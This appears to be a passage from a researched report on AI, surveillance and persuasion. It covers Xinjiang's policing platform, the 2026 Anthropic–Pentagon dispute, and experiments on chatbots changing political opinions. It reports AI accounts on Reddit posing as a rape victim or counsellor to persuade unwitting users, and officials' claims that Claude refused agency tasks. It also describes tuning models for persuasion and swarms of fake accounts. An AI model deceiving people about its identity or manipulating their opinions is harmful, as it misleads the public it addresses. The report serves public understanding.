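Of the 10,098 people the test flags, only 99, or just under 1%, are real targets. The test is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many innocent people that its false flags outnumber its correct ones by about a hundred to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common targets are. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

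The test's flags would be right somewhat more often using the government's own figure. If all 13,000 people it arrested were terrorists, and all belonged to the 13 million Turkic Muslims, then one person in 1,000 was a target. The same test would flag 12,870 of the terrorists and 129,870 other people, so about 9% of its flags would be right. Both assumptions favor the platform.

A second check could help a lot. If an equally accurate test with independent errors examined the 10,098 people in the first example, it would flag about 98 targets and 100 innocent people. But an officer who visits someone knowing that the platform has flagged them isn't an independent judge. The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves, so an officer might think it safer to pass a case on than to clear the suspect.

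Bad detection would ruin a system meant only to find terrorists, but it does less damage to one that also intimidates people. In the example, an innocent person has a 1% chance of being flagged, and if a flag can lead to a camp, many people will change their lives to reduce that chance. But if punishment were completely random, people would gain nothing by staying quiet. Intimidation works best when people believe that some behaviour raises the risk but don't know exactly which, so they avoid anything that might.

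The interviews suggest that people in Xinjiang policed themselves, much as Winston Smith does in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or web pages counted as unlawful. Many others said that they avoided saying anything substantial to family or neighbours, or on social media. Another man, Alim, set off an alarm at a shopping centre after his release from detention, and the police advised him to keep away from public places. When a checkpoint stopped him again, he spent weeks at home and gave up going to internet cafés with his friend. The interviewees were fairly few, and they had left the region or had reason to criticise it. We also can't tell from their accounts how much they feared the software and how much they feared the camps.

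### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues compared places across China with different amounts of facial recognition to study whether AI surveillance reduces opposition. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other public security bodies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, specified a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

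Police forces bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When a prefecture (an administrative district below the province) had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its purchases in the next were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity usually varies. Directly comparing protest in places with more and fewer cameras would therefore mislead, because the cameras could seem to cause the protests that led police to buy them.

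The economists got round this by using weather conditions such as rain and thunder, which affect protests but which the police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to predict when a prefecture was likely to see unrest, based on 18 weather variables combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether conditions equally favourable to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

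They did. In their basic estimate, with unrest, the weather index and past AI purchases all measured in standard deviations, the effect of the weather on unrest was

0.918 − 0.227 × (AI purchases above the average).

In a prefecture with average purchases, a one-unit rise in the weather index was associated with 0.918 more unrest. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, the increase was 0.691, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the economists estimated that the reduction was half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them.

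To check whether the result simply reflected prefectures with more AI being richer or better run, the economists looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. The estimates hold up fairly well, but they aren't overwhelming. Two of the four versions of the main result reach only the 10% significance level, meaning that a result at least that strong would appear by chance up to one time in ten if there were no real effect. The data also depend on news coverage in a country that censors the news. The economists argue that censors don't usually target local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

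The one-quarter reduction is in how much more unrest favourable weather brings. The paper doesn't claim that facial recognition prevented a quarter of China's protests, and it explicitly doesn't attribute the country's political stability mainly to AI.

Repression also helped the technology advance. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control protest can help develop the next generation of it, which foreign governments may also buy.

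### How far along the chain

The first step of the surveillance scenario, collecting data on everyone, came close to reality in Xinjiang, where the authorities wanted information from "everyone in every household". When an identity card dropped out of sight, one explanation officers could choose was that its owner had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch inferred that the platform probably had no link to its counterparts in other regions, since a link would have shown whether the owner had left. The surveillance was also limited by the labor it required. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one described colleagues whose eyes were red from tiredness. Machines that read text and images cheaply would remove much of that limit.

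The evidence is weakest for the second step, in which machines find the dissenters. The platform mostly flagged people whose routines had changed, which is a poor indicator of what they think about the government. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but someone first has to decide that attending makes a person an enemy.

Punishment, by contrast, was real and severe, and it was possible because no one could stop it. Many of the practices in Xinjiang appear to break Chinese law, which requires a warrant to search even a criminal suspect. The former residents Human Rights Watch interviewed gave no sign that officials had shown a warrant before searching their phones, and China has no independent courts where they could have complained.

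The fear in Xinjiang and the smaller protests under facial recognition show that surveillance can make opposition harder, but not that it makes opposition impossible, let alone that it produces a dictatorship nobody can remove. The economists could measure the effect of police AI on unrest only because people in China kept protesting through seven years of heavy buying of the technology.

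## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance

Anthropic sold AI to the US military, but early in 2026 it refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War, use its chatbot Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department answered that it had no interest in doing either, then blacklisted the company for refusing to leave the matter to the law. The dispute concerns the second step of the surveillance scenario, in which machines read what a state has collected, and who is entitled to forbid that use.

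### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Claude was already running on classified networks, where it helped with intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

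In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis software company that partners with Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the operation, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. Both accounts come from interested parties, but the suspicion soured talks that had already gone on for months.

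Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that if Amodei refused, the military could cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use Claude without the company's consent. Governments normally reserve the supply-chain label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

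Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

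### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's main argument is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already covered everything Anthropic was worried about, and the contract terms only added a private company's power to interpret the law for itself.

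The official who spoke to Axios also argued on practical grounds that both prohibitions had a lot of grey area, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude block an application unexpectedly. Officers need to know before an operation that the tools they rely on will work. The government later told the courts that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate.

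In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the department makes military decisions and may choose contractors who share its views. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and said that they might one day be critical for national defence. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, and wrote that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not held up the military's use of Claude. He also said it made little sense to call the company a security risk while threatening to seize its product as essential to security.

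Some facts remain in dispute. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation is hard to reconcile with the government's evidence. In November, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview. If Michael is right, the limits were much wider than the two Anthropic advertised. However, Amodei had listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses.

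The argument from democratic control is strong for a raid or a battle but weaker for domestic surveillance, because the people being watched are the voters whose consent gives the government its authority. Parnell's assurance also depends on what counts as surveillance. An agency that lawfully buys location records for millions of phones may not consider this mass surveillance, and a contract allowing every lawful use would then let it have Claude read them. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, who campaigns against robotic weapons, offered two explanations of the Pentagon's "gray area": either surveillance has become impossible to define, or officials want to do these things but don't want to say so. Public evidence doesn't settle which is right, because officials never explained in detail how they meant to use the technology.

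### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

On the day Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The contract still allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI argued that it had better protection anyway because it controlled how the model ran. The military could use the model only through the cloud, OpenAI's software would check for forbidden uses, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved.

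The surveillance clause was narrower than the announcement suggested. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", so it arguably allowed constrained monitoring, or monitoring using information that was for sale. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) identified location and web-browsing data as the gap. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI could enable *legal* surveillance.

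On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their agreement prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Critics also found gaps in the new text. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* pointed to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which may not cover Americans whose records turn up, as routinely happens, in a large dataset gathered for another purpose. Executive Order 12333, which the contract cites, lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, and these can include Americans' messages.

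A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) noted that the government could change the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies. In the passages OpenAI published, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with the date of a specific version. The surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives, which usually means whichever are in force.

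Still, the amendment weakens the Pentagon's claim that such limits are unworkable. Within a week of giving Anthropic an ultimatum, the Pentagon had agreed in writing not to use a competitor's model to track Americans through bought data. It may have objected less to the limit than to Anthropic's insistence on deciding what the limit covered. Public pressure may also have forced the concession. Anthropic says the compromise wording it received came with "legalese" that would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

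Employees of Google and OpenAI had warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear that a competitor would give in. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified work with xAI, Google and six other technology companies. A supplier's limits can keep its own product out of a surveillance system, but they can't prevent the system from being built if others will sell the same thing.

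### The courts and Congress

Hegseth had made the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation later that month and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and she also threw out Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim". The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

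The other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. In April the court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. American forces were then fighting Iran and, according to CNBC, still using Claude to do so.

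On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable finding of risk, and that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also counted as evidence of risk cases in which Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

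The majority's reasoning also applies to other AI companies, since they all train their own models and most models refuse some requests. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that no company could promise safeguards if the Pentagon could apply this label over any safeguard it disliked. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination, which they called a hallmark of pretext.

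Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

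Congress has done more about weapons than about surveillance. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but in July it did not get the votes needed to begin debate in the full Senate. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the year-end bill at the start of December. Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, have signalled they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

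### What AI adds to data that anyone can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant from a judge to read someone's messages. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that they usually also need one to get a person's location history from a phone company. But apps and websites collect such records too, and companies called data brokers sell them. Government agencies have argued that they may buy what any other customer can. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

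Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless pieces into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Location records may contain no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office identifies its owner fairly well, and an analyst can then link other records to that name. An investigator could always do this for one suspect in a few days, but investigators didn't have the time to do it for everyone.

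Ordinary software could already match names and numbers across databases. Language models can also read unstructured text, such as posts, reviews and complaints, and search it for something as vague as hostility to the government. The platform in Xinjiang, by contrast, mostly seems to have applied simple rules to records. American law largely regulates the point at which the government obtains information, and Scientific American argues that the law was built for an age when humans did the reading. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, the debate was about analysts searching those records, and analysts could look into only a limited number of people.

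By a rough calculation, little of that limit is left. If a government wanted a model to read about 1,000 words on each of America's 260 million adults every day, the model would process around 1,300 tokens per person. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure and price text.

260 million × 1,300 = 338 billion tokens a day

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the bill is about $680,000 a day, or about a quarter of a cent per person. In 2025, list prices for the text a model reads ranged from about ten cents per million tokens for small models to $15 for some of the largest.

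| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $34,000 | $12 million |
| $2 | $676,000 | $247 million |
| $15 | $5.1 million | $1.9 billion |

Even the highest figure is a small part of the roughly $100 billion a year that the United States spends on intelligence. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 120,000 words, so the same task would take about 2.2 million human readers.

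East Germany came closer than most states to employing people on that scale. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million officers. This comparison overstates how many officers AI could replace, however, because Stasi officers also opened letters, followed people and interrogated them. The Stasi had perhaps 180,000 informants as well, who reported what their friends and colleagues said in private, and much of that was never in a record that anybody could buy.

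The sum therefore covers little beyond the model reading the records. Someone also has to buy the data, clean it and match it to the right person, and the records will have gaps for anyone who leaves their phone at home. A single day's records also reveal little unless the model can compare them with earlier ones. If it reread a month of records for everyone each day, the cost at $2 would rise to about $20 million a day.

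Checking the people flagged by mistake could cost more than the computing. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would pick out about 2.6 million adults in a single pass. If checking each of them took an hour, the checks would take 325,000 officers a full working day. For a government that cared about accuracy, AI would move the work from reading to checking, but a government that wanted to intimidate people could skip the checks.

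Technical help is easy to find. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that OpenAI's public chatbot often gave substantive help with surveillance requests. The calculation also leaves out legal limits, which could stop the scheme whatever it costs. Those limits are fairly strong for private messages, but for bought data a supplier's contract terms may be one of the few obstacles. The wording that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated therefore matters more than contract terms usually would.

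### What the polls measured

Two pollsters asked Americans about the dispute while it was going on. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on 25 February, the day before Amodei's refusal. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, "including banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons". Another 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access "to ensure national security". The remaining 18% chose neither. The question combined surveillance with weapons, so we can't tell which of the two mattered to people.

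More than half of respondents (56%) had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Among those who were aware of it, 50% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35% said it was necessary for national security. ITIF's list of main findings gives 47% and 29%, presumably for all respondents. Many respondents were judging a dispute that the pollster had just described to them, and opinions like that can change quickly.

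The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online between 8 and 12 March, after the designation, for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Asked what should happen if an AI company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. When the pollster described the dispute itself, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The wording probably helped Anthropic, because it presented the company's rules as a way "to prevent misuse" and Hegseth as demanding support "without conditions". The description, as the firm reports it, didn't mention surveillance. The firm gives no figure for how many voters had heard of the dispute.

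Change Research's poll split along party lines, with Democrats siding with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans siding with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, although Change Research says that support for Anthropic held across party lines. In the Morning Consult poll, 43% of Republicans had been willing to let companies restrict their technology, and more Republicans called AI mass surveillance too dangerous (45%) than necessary (40%). The samples and questions differ, but many Republicans who dislike mass surveillance seem to have sided with a Republican defence secretary once a pollster named him.

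These answers are mostly opinions about limits and give little evidence of whether people fear a catastrophe. In the Morning Consult poll, 46% said that the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. Seven in ten agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, but the question, as ITIF reports it, did not mention the data that agencies buy without a warrant.

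In the poll, 53% of respondents were "very concerned" about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. But the figures for all six dangers the poll asked about were between 53% and 56%, a range hardly wider than the two-point margin of error. Respondents were as worried about other countries using AI against the United States as about their own government watching them. This looks more like the general unease in the earlier surveys than a particular fear of a surveillance state.

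Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% overnight after OpenAI announced its deal, according to Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. But switching chatbots is free, and people could have done it because they disliked Trump or OpenAI. The support for Anthropic also didn't amount to much trust in AI companies. When Morning Consult asked who should be trusted with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military and 22% an independent review board, while a quarter weren't sure.

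## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

In the manipulation scenario, whoever controls a persuasive enough AI can lead the public to believe almost anything. Researchers have tested part of this claim by having tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots that tried to change their minds. A conversation of about ten minutes usually moved opinions by 2 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is a lot for political campaigning, but much of the change wore off within months, and the researchers paid people to take part.

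### What one conversation does

In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the experiment between December 2024 and May 2025 and reported it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They told each model which side to argue for and covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

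On average, the persuading models moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. This is the average change in people's ratings, not the share of people who changed sides. Someone who went from 30 to 40 would still disagree with the statement. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

People may hold on to a candidate more firmly than to a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The participants included more than 2,300 Americans, about 1,500 Canadians and about 2,100 Poles. Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025)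 reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after roughly six minutes. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that voters in Canada and Poland who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the overall American effect at two to three points and estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. David Rand, a senior member of the research team, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. The shift reached double digits in a smaller test, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had known about Trump for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics, so AI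 may be most persuasive on subjects people have thought about least.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Canadians who had talked to the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to the chatbot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. The chatbot for Carney raised his support by about 5 points from its level before the conversation, and the one for Harris raised hers by 2.1. The researchers did not check how participants actually voted.

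*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten British policy questions and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, paid them £140 an hour and offered £1,000 to the best performer.

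| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The AI's lead in the last row comes from a separate comparison, so the two columns add up to a slightly different total than in the other rows.) Of the people who had started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest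 to the popular fear. But the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, and since ordinary people also converted about a quarter of opponents, many of those opponents can't have held their views very firmly.

AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because the bonus was only £1, the result may not extend to large donations or votes.

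Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of the shift from GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. Lin and colleagues measured how much of each person's immediate change remained, and estimated that about a third of the American effect lasted more than a month. When they compared the two groups of voters directly at that stage, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The longest follow-up is of the contest with the debaters. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The donation effect had disappeared within five months. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would build the effect up again.

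### Facts, training and personal data

The 2025 British study gave its models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to supply facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, which most theories of persuasion would not have predicted. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to listen sympathetically before arguing, as some canvassers do, did worse than the model given that plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

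In the contest with the debaters, the researchers tested this explanation by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished. This is strong evidence that the AI wins by producing more material. It doesn't settle whether the facts are what persuade people, because the limit reduced length, speed and facts at once. People may instead take a long list of arguments as a sign of a good case without weighing each one.

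The amount of text may also explain why another team found chatbots much less persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with about 10,000 Americans that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video. The chatbots ran on older models and had instructions to build rapport and show compassion. They wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply.

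Training specifically for persuasion can also make a chatbot more persuasive. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, whose drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

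A model's size had a fairly small effect on how persuasive it was. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had finished training in different ways, were 3.5 points apart. With the reward model's help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older, less persuasive version of GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so AI companies could not stop a determined propagandist by refusing to supply one.

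Personal data, which worries people most, made little difference. The British researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. This made the models 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports American experiments in which messages tailored to the reader were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A chatbot may have little need for a profile, because it can answer whatever objection the person types.

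### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The British researchers used an AI system, which they had checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the models' claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

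The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and with different models. An AI system did the fact-checking. To check it for bias, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to a panel of Democrats and Republicans in nearly equal numbers, and the panel on average agreed with every one.

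The persuasion in these experiments looks very different from Huxley's drugs and conditioning. People changed their minds because a machine gave them many reasons, most of them true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate the models are and what they replace. But someone who controls which true facts a person hears can mislead them without lying, and a fact-checker who rates each claim separately wouldn't notice.

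### From a conversation to an electorate

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk to a stranger about politics for money. To find out how many people would do so in ordinary life, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with their bot. One version of the ad offered $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

The researchers then imagined showing the same advertisement to 130 million people, about half of American adults. They assumed that each conversation would add 5 percentage points of support, the effect that remained after five weeks in their experiment.

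130 million × (73 ÷ 8,253) ≈ 1.15 million conversations

1.15 million × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

Support rises by 5 points among people who talk to the chatbot, but by about 0.04 points among everyone who sees the advertisement, or one vote for every 2,300 people. In 2020, Donald Trump lost Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined total of fewer than 43,000 votes, and winning all three would have tied the Electoral College. If the advertisement had reached half of the roughly 18 million adults in those states, it would have produced about 4,000 votes at that rate. Even if all of those voters had switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would have changed by only 8,000.

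The estimate is probably generous. It counts a change of opinion on one policy as a vote, and it assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as paid participants and that a university's advertisement, which people tend to trust, is typical.

Chen and colleagues calculated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by video advertising, but their assumptions heavily favour the chatbot. To reflect the difference between an experiment and real life, they cut the video's effect to 1% of what they had measured, the lowest figure any of the 12 experts they consulted had suggested, but did not cut the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median figure of 14%, winning a vote by video would cost about $7.

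### Networks of fake accounts

A propagandist could avoid having to recruit people by sending the AI to places where they are already talking. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Bostrom and Rand, warn of "swarms" of cooperating AI agents that copy the way people behave online. A few hundred accounts that seem to be ordinary people agreeing with each other could make a fringe view look popular without winning a long argument with anyone. The paper is a forecast, and the researchers say the eventual impact is not predetermined.

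In the best-known field trial of AI persuasion, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling its users or volunteer moderators. People on the forum post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and for some comments another model had inferred the age, sex and politics of the person being answered from their earlier posts. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers gave up plans to publish.

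In a draft, the team claimed that the AI comments had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments usually did. This figure is uncertain because no journal reviewed the draft, and the human comments came from ordinary users who had no particular incentive to persuade anyone. People also go to that forum hoping to hear a good counter-argument, which probably makes them easier to persuade than most people online. But the experiment did show that AI accounts with invented life stories could take part in political discussion for months and pass as people. The draft reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing the comments.

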